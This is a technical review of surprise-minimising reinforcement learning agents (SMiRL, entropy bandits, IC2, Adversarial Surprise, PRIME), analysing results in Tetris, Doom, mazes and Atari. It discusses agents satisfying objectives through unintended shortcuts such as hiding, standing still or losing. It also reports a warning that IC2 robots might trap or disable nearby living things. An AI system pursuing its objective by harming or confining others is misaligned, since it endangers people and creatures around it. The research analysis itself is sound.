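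SMiRL lowered the share of episodes with falls in all three balancing tasks. On Cliff, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground and steady itself at the edge. On Treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on the belt for longer. On Pedestal, it learned to react to the disturbances and reliably stayed up. When trained to seek novelty instead, the robot jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in many different ways.

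In the first version of the paper, Berseth and colleagues trained five agents per method for the games and three for the robot, each from a different random seed. For the conference version, they used six seeds in some experiments and twelve in others. These are enough seeds to detect a difference as large as the one in Tetris, where one agent stops dying and another gets steadily worse, but they are less helpful for ranking methods with similar results, such as SMiRL and the oracle in TakeCover.

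### Where surprise alone was not enough

On the treadmill, a robot that walked steadily would have scored better than one that hopped on both SMiRL's measure and the designer's, because it would have fallen off less often. Yet SMiRL alone had difficulty producing a walking gait. When Berseth and colleagues added ICM's novelty reward, the gait improved and the robot stayed on the belt longer. On Pedestal, adding the same reward sped up learning but left final performance about the same.

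A reward for novelty can work alongside SMiRL because SMiRL measures surprise only against the current episode. A robot can satisfy both rewards by trying a gait it has never used before and then repeating it until the episode ends. The novelty reward helped on the treadmill because it encouraged exploration. An agent can't learn to prefer a steady walk until it has tried something like one, and SMiRL gives it no more reason to experiment than any other reward would.

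The other case is a navigation game called HauntedHouse. The agent starts on the left of a map, where enemies pursue it. They can't enter a safe room on the right, but to reach it the agent has to go down hallways and find doors whose positions change each episode. The hallways are unfamiliar, so the trip raises surprise before lowering it.

In the trained policy, surprise was higher at the start of the episode and much lower later on, which Berseth and colleagues call delayed gratification. As an invented example, suppose that being chased produces 1.5 nats of surprise per turn, searching for the door produces 4 nats per turn for ten turns, and the safe room produces 0.2 nats per turn. Over 100 turns, surprise totals 150 nats if the agent stays put and 58 if it searches. Over 20 turns, the totals are 30 and 42. So the same reward can produce an agent that looks for safety or one that doesn't,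 depending on the episode length the programmer sets.

This answers part of the dark room objection, because it shows that minimising surprise can make it worthwhile for an agent to leave a familiar place and search for an unfamiliar one, even when the value of the final policy includes no term for curiosity. However, the agent may not discover this unaided. Until it reached the safe room, it had experienced only the added surprise of the hallway, and to get there it needed a count-based bonus, an extra reward for visiting states it had seldom visited.

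### Why clear rows when a full board is just as predictable?

A Tetris board that stayed full would be perfectly predictable. Every θᵢ would approach 1, and the reward would approach zero, its highest possible value. A board that stayed empty would earn the same reward. Because the formula treats full and empty cells alike, it can't by itself explain why the agent prefers to clear rows.

Berseth points out that as an episode progresses, the model comes to predict blocks only in the bottom row, which encourages the agent to clear the blocks above that row. This accurately describes the trained agent, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't learn to predict a tall stack.

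The rules of the game largely explain this. Every turn adds three squares, so neither a full board nor an empty one can last. Blocks leave the board only when the player completes a row or loses. According to the appendix, a loss resets the board but doesn't end the episode, and the history keeps accumulating. A loss therefore empties many cells at once, while the model is still based on a history that includes the old stack.

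How much this matters can be worked out for a simplified game in which every piece is a straight line of three squares. Here are four players who each repeat a fixed routine on the four-by-ten board, with the average surprise that each would have once the density model had settled:

| Player | Average surprise per turn (nats) | Rows cleared in 100 turns | Games lost in 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
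| Mixed: one piece flat, one upright in the gap beside it, then two flat | 2.9 | 75 | 0 |
| Upright: one piece on end in each column in turn | 5.5 | 75 | 0 |
| Tower: every piece on end in the same column | 5.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Flat stack: every piece flat across the same three columns | 14.7 | 0 | 10 |

The mixed player has the lowest surprise of the four and plays perfectly. It leaves at most three squares on the board after any turn, so few cells change. The flat stacker builds up nine incomplete rows and then loses them all, so 27 cells keep switching between full and empty. An agent that moved from the bottom of this table to the top would learn to play Tetris by lowering its surprise, much as SMiRL did.

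However, the two players in the middle rows have identical average surprise, even though the upright player never loses and the tower builder loses every fourth turn. In both routines, three cells are full three-quarters of the time, three half the time and three a quarter of the time. The reward does not depend on whether those cells lie side by side or one above another, or on whether they emptied because the player completed three rows or because the game ended. The tower builder also loses more often than the flat stacker, despite having much lower surprise. In this game, the very lowest surprise leads to good play, but above that level surprise is a poor guide to who plays better.

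The results in the table also depend on the simple density model, which treats each cell separately. A more accurate model would learn how often each whole board occurs. The mixed, upright and tower players each cycle through four boards, so under that model each would have an average surprise of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A player who lost 25 games would have the same average surprise as one who cleared 75 rows, so there would be no incentive in this example to keep the board tidy. The simple model favours a tidy board because it adds surprise for every cell that changes.

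### What happens when the agent loses

In Tetris the reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero. If losing ended the episode, an agent would learn to lose as quickly as possible, because that would stop negative rewards from accumulating. At the averages in the table, the mixed player would total -294 nats over 100 turns, while the tower builder would total about -22 because its game would end after four turns. A model that had to learn from scratch would make both totals more negative, but the tower builder's would still be far higher.

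Berseth and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the episodes. Besides the resets in Tetris, they run Doom in "god mode", in which the player can't die. Fireballs still hit it, and it still sees the explosions, but it can't escape further surprise by dying.

If death had ended the episode in Doom, the units used for pixel brightness could have determined whether the agent tried to survive. The reward is the logarithm of a probability density, which can be positive or negative for continuous values. For a pixel exactly at its average, the reward is −log σ, where σ is the pixel's standard deviation, so it is +2.3 if σ is 0.1 and −2.3 if σ is 10. Recording brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 5.5 nats per pixel, or about 720 nats a turn for an image of 10 by 13 pixels. When every episode has the same length, this lowers every policy's total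 reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

The same concern applies to the robot. If its rewards happened to be positive, it would avoid any fall that ended the episode early, whether or not falling was surprising. An appendix to the conference version is therefore important because it covers humanoid runs without early termination, where episode length gives the robot no reason to stay on its feet.

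Fixing the episode length doesn't remove every problem. Suppose a version of Tetris showed the final board after a loss until the 100 turns, or 1,000, were up. The frozen board would become more familiar with every frame, while the mixed player would continue to incur 2.9 nats of surprise a turn. In a long enough episode, losing would be the better policy for minimising surprise. SMiRL's success at Tetris therefore depends partly on what the screen shows after a loss, a design choice unrelated to how well anyone plays.

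### Choosing what the agent can be surprised by

Berseth and colleagues note in their discussion that the choice of state representation strongly influences how a surprise minimiser behaves. Adding or removing a kind of observation makes the agent more or less surprised by the same events. They suggest that designers might use this to specify tasks by choosing what the agent observes.

The treadmill robot's state, as described, contains joint rotations and velocities but not the robot's position along the belt. A robot that stood still would drift backwards at a constant speed, and its state would not change until it fell off the end, so only the fall would be surprising. If the state also included position, drifting would be a steady source of surprise, and minimising surprise would favour keeping pace with the belt from the first step. The designer could add position without specifying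 a reward for walking.

The compressed description had a similar effect in the experiments. On Treadmill, measuring surprise on the autoencoder's output led to substantially more successful locomotion than measuring it on the raw state. The robot and the belt were the same in both cases, but the autoencoder altered which changes in the robot's state counted as large.

This makes "no task reward" a weaker condition than it sounds. SMiRL never sees the score, but someone chose the pixels, their resolution and the density model, and those choices help determine which behaviour its objective rewards most. Their influence is less direct than that of a fixed target distribution that stands in for a reward, and nobody seems to have chosen them to make SMiRL win. Still, the finding that SMiRL plays Tetris well applies to Tetris represented cell by cell.

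A designer can also influence the agent by filling in its history. Berseth and colleagues put a picture of a desired Tetris board, showing either a box or a checkerboard, into the history before the first turn, and the agent went on to reach boards that imitated it. This basic form of imitation learning requires no record of the actions that would produce the pattern and no change to the algorithm.

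Seeding the history with the designer's picture makes SMiRL's objective somewhat more like a fixed target. At the start of the episode, the history contains only this picture, so surprise measures distance from what the designer wants. The agent's own frames dilute the picture as they accumulate. If the history begins with 50 copies, the picture makes up half of it after 50 turns and a third after 100. An agent that fails to reproduce the picture early on will increasingly be rewarded for whatever it did instead.

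The checkerboard contains no complete rows, so a good Tetris player would avoid building it. The agent aims for it when given a different starting history, even though the reward formula is the same. The agent clears rows, as in the main result, when it starts with an ordinary opening board and has to find its own equilibrium.

### Which claim about task reward this supports

The experiments are good evidence that a policy trained only to minimise surprise can earn a high task reward. In Tetris, such a policy matched an agent trained on the score, and in TakeCover it came close. In the task with a marble on a tray, however, the policy with the lowest entropy earned less than random play.

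These results are much weaker evidence for a correlation across policies. Berseth and colleagues found that novelty-seeking agents did badly where SMiRL did well. That fits a negative correlation between surprise and score, but they compared only a handful of training methods, not a broad range of policies. A broader sample would be needed because, in the simplified Tetris game, the least surprised player is the best one, yet two equally surprised players get opposite results. The novelty seekers were also optimising a different kind of surprise, so their poor scores don't show how an agent would perform if trained on SMiRL's own reward with its sign reversed.

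The choice of environments further limits the result. In each task, the event that the designer wants to avoid also disrupts the agent's observations. A lost game empties the board, a hit fills the screen with an explosion, and a fall leaves the robot in one of many irregular poses. Berseth and colleagues say they didn't choose these environments only because they suit SMiRL, and argue that constant disturbance makes them more realistic than the usual static benchmarks. They may be right about the real world, but the same objective can fail completely when the task is something else, such as reaching a particular place. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise minimiser in a static maze with a single goal, and it learned to stand still.

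## Choosing between less and more surprise by what the agent can control

Learning to minimise surprise led one agent to clear rows in Tetris and another to stand still in a maze. A designer would like to know beforehand which environments suit an agent that minimises surprise and which suit one that seeks it. Berseth and colleagues proposed a test for this, and Hugessen and colleagues, including Berseth, later built a similar test into the agent itself. Both tests ignore the task reward. They compare trained agents with one that acts at random, and favour whichever objective moves state entropy further from the random agent's level.

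### The entropy gap in seven games

For each game, Berseth and colleagues measured the state entropy of a random agent, of an agent trained with SMiRL, and of an agent trained to seek novelty. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from that of each trained agent and added the two differences:

total = (H_minimiser − H_random) + (H_novelty − H_random)

Suppose the random agent has an entropy of 10 nats, the minimiser 4 and the novelty seeker 12. The differences from the random agent are −6 and +2, which sum to −4. A negative total means the minimiser lowered entropy more than the novelty seeker raised it, which Berseth and colleagues took as a sign that their method suits the game. A positive total favours novelty seeking.

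| Game | Total (nats) | Objective favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Assault (Atari) | −45.6 | Less surprise |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −43.4 | Less surprise |
| Tetris | −10.4 | Less surprise |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −8.5 | Less surprise |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | −8.3 | Less surprise |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 4.3 | More surprise |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 14.3 | More surprise |

Tetris and TakeCover, where SMiRL played about as well as an agent trained on the score, both have negative totals, as they should. (The raw entropies for TakeCover, from three seeds, add up to −6.1 instead of −8.5, which is still negative.)

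The total alone doesn't show how much the agents could change entropy, though. Gravitar's 4.3 is the sum of +30.8 and −26.5, so the trained agents could raise or lower entropy substantially, but an environment that ignored the agent's actions would also have a total near zero. Space Invaders and Tetris look alike in the table, yet the minimiser removed about 70% of the random agent's entropy in Tetris and only about 5% in Space Invaders. The size of a total also depends on how many pixels or cells the density model covers, so −45.6 in one game can't be compared directly with −8.3 in another.

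### A bandit that picks the direction

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture Of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had already objected that an agent built only to raise surprise, or only to lower it, relies on the environment's own entropy being low or high, respectively. They trained one agent to alternate between the two objectives on a fixed schedule. Hugessen and colleagues wanted the choice to depend on the environment, so they used a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown, to select the objective.

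Before training starts, a random agent plays some episodes. Its density model has a certain entropy at the end of each one, and the average of these is H_random. From then on, the bandit decides before every episode whether to reward surprise or to penalise it, and the agent plays the whole episode under that rule. When the episode ends, the bandit receives a payoff of its own:

f = |H_end − H_random| / |H_random|

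Here H_end is the entropy of the density model at the end of that episode. If H_random is 10 nats, a surprise-minimising episode that ends at 7 nats yields 0.3, and a surprise-maximising episode that ends at 11 nats yields 0.1.

The bandit keeps a running average of the payoffs from each option. To avoid dropping an option too early, it adds a bonus of c√(ln t / N) to each average, where t is the number of episodes so far and N is the number that used that option. It then picks the option with the larger sum. Hugessen and colleagues set c to 2 in the large maze and in a set of small Atari-like games, and to √2 elsewhere. Suppose the average payoffs are 0.3 for minimising and 0.1 for maximising after 100 episodes divided equally. With c = √2, the bonus is 0.43 for both options, so the bandit picks minimising, with a sum of 0.73 against 0.53. If the payoffs stayed at those values for 100,000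 episodes, the bandit would use the weaker option in only about 500 of them. With payoffs of 0.30 and 0.28, it would do so in about 17,000. An agent that can control surprise only slightly better in one direction than in the other therefore trains on a mixture of the two objectives for a long time.

As long as the minimiser lowers entropy and the maximiser raises it, the bandit and the test of Berseth and colleagues favour the same direction. But the bandit's reward measures how far entropy ends from the random level, regardless of sign, so an episode meant to lower surprise gets the same reward whether entropy ends well above that level or equally far below it.

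The payoff also reflects only what the agent has achieved so far. In the HauntedHouse game, for example, a surprise minimiser barely lowers entropy until it finds the safe room. A bandit could therefore stop choosing to minimise surprise before the agent has learned how. The bonus makes this less likely, but it doesn't estimate how much entropy the agent will be able to remove after more practice.

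Dividing by H_random turns the change into a percentage. That works for boards and mazes, where each cell is either full or empty and entropy can't be negative. For camera-like images, Hugessen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each pixel, so changing the units of brightness shifts every agent's entropy by the same constant. A drop of 300 nats is still 300 nats, but it could be 30% of the random agent's entropy in one set of units and 1% in another. The change of units doesn't affect which option is better, but when both percentages are tiny, the exploration bonus dominates and the bandit keeps trying both.

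Furutanpey and Dustdar raise a different objection, that switching makes the reward non-stationary. The same board can earn a reward in one episode and a penalty in the next, though the environment has not changed. Hugessen and colleagues partly address this by giving the policy the bandit's choice as input, along with the density model's parameters, so that one network can learn separate behaviour for each rule. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a direct comparison with the bandit to later work.

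### Mazes, Tetris and butterflies

Hugessen and colleagues compared their adaptive agent with a surprise minimiser, a surprise maximiser, a random agent and an agent trained on the task reward. The maximiser used SMiRL's reward with the sign reversed, so its objective was the exact opposite of the minimiser's, unlike those of the novelty seekers that Berseth and colleagues tested. Each agent trained for ten million steps, and the results are averages over five seeds.

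The maze never changes and has a single exit, which earns one point. The small version is 10 cells by 10, and the large one is 32 by 32. The minimiser stood still, and did so again when Furutanpey and Dustdar repeated the small maze in 2026. The bandit settled on maximising, and it and the maximiser were the only agents that found the exit consistently. Even the agent trained on the exit reward was less reliable, presumably because it learned nothing from that reward until it had reached the exit by chance.

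Raising entropy need not have won. The only thing that moves in the maze is the agent, and the density model gives each cell its own probability of holding it. For an agent that divides its time equally among n cells, the model's entropy is

H = −ln(1/n) − (n − 1) ln(1 − 1/n)

The entropy is zero for one cell, 1.91 nats for three, 2.50 for five and 4.68 for forty. Suppose a random agent keeps bumping into walls and covers three cells, while a trained explorer covers forty. Standing still removes all of the random agent's entropy and gives the bandit a reward of 1. Exploring gives 1.45, so the bandit chooses to explore. If the random agent covers five cells instead, standing still gives the same reward but exploring gives only 0.87. The bandit then chooses to stand still, even though exploring is as good a way to find the exit as before.

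In Tetris the bandit settled on lowering surprise. The minimiser, the adaptive agent and the agent trained on the game's reward all learned to survive the full 200 turns. Hugessen and colleagues found surprise minimisation a better learning signal than the game's reward. They describe that reward as one for clearing rows, but their appendix lists it as −100 for losing and zero on every other turn. The result may therefore again owe as much to frequent feedback as to surprise, and a reward for each cleared row would have been a harder comparison.

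In the third environment, Butterflies, the agent earns a point for each randomly moving butterfly it catches. Caught butterflies disappear from the map, so catching them lowers state entropy. On the large 32×32 map, the random agent caught few butterflies. The minimiser learned to catch them, while the maximiser learned to avoid them. The bandit settled on minimising, and the adaptive agent caught more than half the butterflies without ever observing its score.

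On the small 10-by-10 map, even the random agent caught most of the butterflies. The minimiser and the maximiser changed entropy by about the same amount there, and the adaptive agent's bandit settled on maximising. Hugessen and colleagues write that the adaptive agent earns high task rewards in all these environments, matching or beating the agent trained on the task. That claim is hard to reconcile with the small-map result, because maximising entropy teaches an agent to avoid butterflies.

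They then varied the number of butterflies on the large map. With very few, the bandit chose to minimise surprise and the agent caught nearly all of them. At low and medium densities, the bandit switched between the objectives. At high and very high densities, it chose to maximise surprise, and the agent's return was low.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. If there are ten butterflies and each uncaught one adds 4 nats to the final entropy, the minimiser catches all ten and the maximiser catches none.

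| Caught by random agent | H_random (nats) | Payoff for minimising | Payoff for maximising | Caught by the agent the bandit picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 or 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The bandit is rewarded for how far the agent's entropy is from that of random play. On a crowded map, random play already does well at the task because an agent can hardly move without catching something, so the easiest way to differ from it is to do worse. When this happens, the algorithm correctly finds the direction in which the agent has more control over entropy, but the designer wanted the other direction.

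### Small Atari games and full-size ones

Hugessen and colleagues designed the maze and the butterflies to favour one objective or the other. They also used MinAtar, whose environments were not chosen with entropy in mind. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) reduces five Atari games to a 10-by-10 grid, with yes-or-no values that record what each cell contains. The games keep the general mechanics of the originals, but the agent does not have to interpret a screen.

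In all five, the bandit picked the objective that changed entropy more, although in some games the two were close. The return was another matter:

| MinAtar game | Result |
|---|---|
| Freeway | The adaptive agent scored about as well as the agent trained on the score |
| Breakout | Similar to Freeway |
| Seaquest, Space Invaders, Asterix | The agent trained on the score ended with about the same entropy as the random agent |

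In the last three games, how spread out a player's states are does not distinguish a trained player from a random one. If both end at 30 nats, an agent rewarded for reaching 25 or 35 moves away from the skilled player's level. Other good policies could exist at 25 or 35 nats, so the objective might still work, but equal entropies remove the reason to expect it to. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that Space Invaders and Seaquest are poor candidates for entropy control.

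A designer couldn't have learned this from the bandit's payoffs. Finding where skilled play lies required training an agent on the score, which someone using a self-organising objective hopes to avoid.

Hugessen and colleagues also tried one full-size Atari game, Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. The minimiser scored zero. The maximiser scored fairly well, the adaptive agent slightly better, and the agent trained on the score best. On their project page, they describe one agent that lowers entropy by not moving and another that raises it by moving up and down, which will sometimes take the chicken across the road.

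They see the adaptive agent's small lead over the maximiser as a hint that mixing the objectives produces behaviour that neither objective produces alone. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one game and five seeds.

The minimiser's score of zero in Freeway also conflicts with an earlier result. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) compared its own method with SMiRL agents trained on several full-size Atari games, again with five seeds. Freeway was SMiRL's best game, which Fickinger and colleagues attribute to the close link there between low entropy and staying alive without being hit by cars. But a chicken that never leaves the kerb isn't hit either, and it scores nothing. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and Fickinger and colleagues also describe more than one kind of density model, so any of several differences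 might explain the conflict. The chicken takes up very little of the screen and the traffic moves whatever the player does, so the surprise reward may have only a weak influence on the chicken's behaviour.

Space Invaders is the only Atari game for which Berseth and colleagues published an entropy gap and Hugessen and colleagues published returns. The gap was −8.3, in favour of minimising surprise. In Hugessen and colleagues' study, the agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as the random agent, so low entropy didn't indicate good play. The comparison is loose because the gap comes from the Atari screen and the returns from the MinAtar grid. An alien that fills one cell of the grid covers many pixels on the screen, and the two density models treat it differently. The novelty seeker and the surprise maximiser were also trained on different rewards.

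Fickinger and colleagues provide a closer check, since they also used the full-size game. Their SMiRL agent did poorly in both Space Invaders and Assault, although Assault has the most favourable gap in the table, −45.6. They say that outside Freeway the agent avoided entropy by hiding from enemies. In a game that awards points for shooting, hiding can lower entropy considerably and still earn very little. The poor result in Space Invaders might have been predictable from the small drop in entropy, about 5% of the random agent's, but the result in Assault was not predictable from the total.

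### Control over entropy and the value of the result

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the interesting direction for entropy is the one in which the agent can change it more. The marble on the knocked tray is a counterexample. Random play already has the maximum entropy of 1.39 nats, so maximising cannot raise it. A minimiser that holds the marble against a wall lowers entropy to 0.33 nats, a relative change of 0.76. Both the bandit and the entropy gap therefore favour minimising surprise, yet holding the marble against either wall earns fewer points than random play.

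Controllable entropy is still worth measuring. If no trained agent can move entropy away from the random level, an agent can learn little from a reward based on entropy, and the designer can try another learning signal. The two differences are more useful for this check than their sum, as Gravitar shows. A large difference in either direction means that the agent's actions affect how its states are distributed, but it doesn't show whether the agent did this by clearing a board, hiding behind a wall or leaving every butterfly uncaught.

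Someone has to supply that information. Hugessen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a bandit adjusts an agent's training based on the task reward. On the crowded butterfly map, such a bandit would probably have favoured minimising surprise, because the agent catches more butterflies that way. But it would need a count of the butterflies caught, which is the score the agent was supposed to do without.

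## Hidden states, opposed policies and information gain

An agent can lower its surprise as effectively by hiding from enemies as by shooting them. Several researchers have tried to weaken the incentive to hide without giving the agent the task reward. They have measured surprise on something other than the screen, added an opponent that forces the agent out of hiding, or rewarded only surprise that more experience would remove.

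### Surprise about things out of view

SMiRL's Tetris agent always sees the whole board, so it can't hide a block from itself by looking elsewhere. But a robot with a camera can make a moving object vanish from its images by turning away. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues designed an agent for which turning away doesn't help. They call the method Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2).

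The agent learns a model of the hidden state, meaning whatever in the world produces its images, including objects it can't currently see. After each image, the model updates its belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. While an object is in view, the belief about its position is concentrated on one place. Once the object is out of view, a good model still represents it as moving, so the belief spreads over the places it might have gone.

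IC2 aims to keep the agent's average belief over an episode as concentrated as possible. The entropy of that average has two parts:

H(average belief) = average H(belief) + average KL(belief ‖ average belief)

The first part is how unsure the agent is at a typical moment, and the second is how much its beliefs change during the episode. To make both small, the agent has to find out where things are and then stop them from moving.

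Suppose an object wanders among four positions, spending equal time in each, and the agent can face a blank wall, watch the object, or stop it. The entropies in nats are:

| Behaviour | Entropy of the images | Average uncertainty | Change in beliefs | Entropy of the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the wall | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Watches the object | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Stops the object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

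An agent that measures surprise on images does equally well by facing the wall or stopping the object, and facing the wall is easier. When entropy is measured on hidden states instead, facing the wall gives the highest possible value. An agent that has stopped the object can then look anywhere without losing track of it.

This works only if the model represents the object. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a second policy to go where the model is least reliable, as measured by disagreement among several versions of it. The data this policy collects improve the model, but the policy under test doesn't learn from them directly.

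They also tried several rewards based on the same beliefs. Niche creation applies SMiRL's reward to hidden states and penalises the total in the last column of the table. IC2 penalises only the change in beliefs. In theory, this makes IC2 the weaker of the two, because an agent that faced the wall from the first turn and never learned anything about the object would receive no penalty. A third, state information gain, rewards the agent for each image that makes its beliefs more certain, and a fourth adds this reward to niche creation.

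### Capture and control in four environments

TwoRoom has an empty room next to a room of moving particles, and the agent can freeze any particle it can see. A larger version has five particles. In OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a three-dimensional room, and the agent can freeze it or pin it against a wall. DefendTheCenter is a Doom game in which the player stands in the middle of a circular arena and turns to shoot approaching monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each agent for five million steps with three random seeds. They compared these agents with an oracle, which was an agent trained on the game's score in Doom and a script given the position of every object in the other environments.

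| Agent | TwoRoom: particles frozen | Large TwoRoom: particles frozen | OneRoomCapture3D: time box is captured | DefendTheCenter: monsters killed | DefendTheCenter: game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on images | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 | 1,919 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 | 2,114 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 | 2,182 |
| State information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 | 1,929 |
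| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0 | 1,964 |
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 | 2,506 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 | 2,551 |

SMiRL on images did worse than random actions on every measure, because it learned to avoid seeing moving objects. It had done much better in TakeCover, where the player can only step left or right and so can't turn away from the fireballs.

Moving SMiRL's reward from images to hidden states did not fix it. The niche-creation agent froze, captured and killed less than an agent taking random actions, although its Doom score was slightly higher. The example with four positions suggests one reason. Facing the wall and watching the object give the same average-belief entropy, so until the agent has learned to stop the object, it gets no extra reward for going near it. Adding information gain rewards the agent for watching, which brings it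 close enough to discover freezing. In Doom, the added term seems to have dominated the objective. That agent kept monsters in view and killed none, although Rhinehart and colleagues credit it with a high degree of control in every environment.

IC2 did well in all four, which its formula alone doesn't explain. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that because IC2's reward doesn't penalise uncertainty, the agent explores more, meets more monsters and so removes more of them. A real agent also glimpses things by accident, and each glimpse changes its belief, so facing the wall is probably always penalised more than in the example.

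In three of these environments, success means that the agent stopped something from moving, which is close to what the objective itself rewards. DefendTheCenter is the better test because its score comes from the game. IC2 closed about 90% of the gap between random play and the agent trained on that score. This result comes from one game with three seeds, but IC2 was trained without the score. Rhinehart and colleagues also warn that robots running IC2 might learn to meet the objective by trapping or disabling each other or nearby living things, because a trapped neighbour is easier to predict.

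### Two policies that share one body

IC2 needs a good model of hidden states, but Adversarial Surprise, a method from Fickinger and colleagues, does not. Two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps and tries to leave the agent in a surprising situation. The Control policy then takes over and tries to return the agent to a predictable one.

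Control's reward at each step is SMiRL's, log p(oₜ), where oₜ is the latest observation. Explore receives the negative of Control's total, on the last step of its own turn. The game is therefore

max over Explore, min over Control, of E[ Σ −log p(oₜ) ]

with the sum taken over Control's turn. Explore earns nothing for surprise during its own turn. A room full of flashing lights is useful to it only if Control can't get out in time. In practice, Fickinger and colleagues count surprise only in the second half of Control's turn, which gives Control time to take a step that is surprising at first and calming later.

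In one small test, the agent started in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. Control first learned to walk into the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and stand as far from the door as possible, so that Control ran out of time. Control then learned to lock the door from inside the dark room during its first turn. A single surprise minimiser can learn to walk into the dark room, but without an opponent it has little reason to learn to lock the door.

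### The coverage theorem

A plain surprise maximiser gets stuck in front of noise, and Fickinger and colleagues show why with a short calculation. They assume that each observation can come from only one hidden state. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

H(observations) = average H(observation | state) + H(states)

The first part is noise, such as the flicker of lights in a room where nothing else changes. The second is the state entropy, which a designer interested in exploration would want to raise. If the agent can divide its time freely among the states, it maximises the sum by spending time in each state in proportion to eʰ, where h is the noise in that state. If nine of ten rooms have no noise and the tenth has 5 nats, the agent spends 94% of its time in the tenth.

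Their theorem states that Adversarial Surprise avoids this if dark rooms are common enough. A dark room here is any state with the lowest noise in the environment, and T is the length of Control's turn. Besides the assumption about observations, the theorem requires that:

- every state has a dark room within T steps, counting the journey in both directions;
- from every state, Control can reach some dark room in exactly T steps, with certainty;
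- whenever the agent can get from a state to a dark room within T steps, it can also get back within T steps.

Under these conditions, when both policies play optimally, every state in the environment lies within T steps of some state that the agent visits.

The proof relies on the fact that Control can always finish in a dark room, which keeps the noise term at its minimum whatever Explore does. Explore can then raise the entropy only by spreading the agent over more of the dark rooms, and every state is near one of them.

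That last step leaves out Control's choice of which dark room to end in. Control can lower the entropy further by always choosing the same one. If it can reach a single dark room from anywhere, Explore's reward no longer depends on where Explore has been. The conclusion then holds without any exploration, because that room is already near everything.

The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. Two identical blank walls in different places violate the assumption about observations, and any irreversible step, such as falling off a ledge, can violate the requirement that the agent be able to return. The theorem also covers only where the agent goes, so experiments must test whether visiting more places earns more points.

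### Scores in games the agents never trained to win

Fickinger and colleagues expected a link between their objective and game scores, though they write that there's no reason to expect it in every environment. Video games usually reward progress, which takes the player to new places, and punish death, which sends the player back to the start without warning. An agent that seeks new places and avoids sudden jumps should therefore do reasonably well.

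They trained Adversarial Surprise and four other methods, including SMiRL and the novelty seeker RND, on intrinsic reward alone, and then measured the game score:

| Game | Highest score | What SMiRL learned |
|---|---|---|
| Assault (Atari) | Adversarial Surprise | Hid from enemies |
| Berzerk (Atari) | Adversarial Surprise | Hid from enemies |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | Adversarial Surprise | Hid from enemies |
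| Freeway (Atari) | SMiRL | Stayed clear of cars |
| TakeCover (Doom) | Adversarial Surprise | Left the right-hand edge of the map unexplored early in training |

In several of these games, the trained agents learned to shoot enemies and hide behind barriers. RND sometimes scored well early, but its score often fell as training continued because fewer screens were unfamiliar enough to produce a novelty reward.

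These results are presented as learning curves rather than tables of scores, and the margins are hard to trust because of how the runs were selected. The caption to the Atari curves lists five seeds per method, but an appendix describes running six and plotting the best three to show best-case performance. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the average of the best three out of six will be about 0.7 standard deviations above the true average. A method with a standard deviation of 100 points therefore gains about 70 points from this selection, while one with a standard deviation of 10 gains about 7. Training two competing policies may well be less stable, so the selection could raise Adversarial Surprise's scores more than its rivals'.

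Zhao and colleagues trained one network on both objectives, without competing policies. In their method, Mixture of Surprises, the network receives a list of random numbers that selects a behaviour. In the first half of each episode the numbers are positive and the agent earns reward for spreading out its states. In the second half the numbers are negative and the reward changes sign. After two million steps, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the task reward in each of 12 tasks for simulated robots, with 12 seeds. Its typical score was 6% above that of CIC, the same method with only the spreading half, and most of the gain came from a four-legged robot (for example, 485 against 376 at running). Adversarial Surprise, which Zhao and colleagues reran under the same rules, scored lower than the mixture on every task but one. In Doom, the mixture beat a version trained only to lower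 surprise, with 63,497 against 51,793 in TakeCover and 510 against 462 in DefendTheLine. All of these scores came after training on the task itself, so they are evidence that mixed training is good preparation, but they don't show that controlling surprise earns task reward by itself.

### Paying only for surprise that learning can remove

Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that an agent shouldn't have to choose between more and less surprise. Their method, PRIME, dates from July 2026 and uses one reward throughout training. Its target for an action a in state s is

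information gain − λ × irreducible noise

Irreducible noise is the entropy the next state would still have if the agent knew the environment perfectly. Expected surprise is the sum of this noise and information gain, so the target equals expected surprise minus (1 + λ) times the irreducible noise.

Suppose an agent can try a door that is either always locked or always unlocked, with even odds, or toss a coin that it knows to be fair. Both have an expected surprise of 0.69 nats. The door's surprise is all information gain, since one try shows whether it is locked, while the coin's is all noise. With λ at 0.5, the value Furutanpey and Dustdar use, the door scores 0.69 and the coin −0.35, so the agent tries the door. After that, the door scores 0 and the coin still scores −0.35, so the same formula that made the agent seek surprise now makes it avoid surprise by not tossing the coin.

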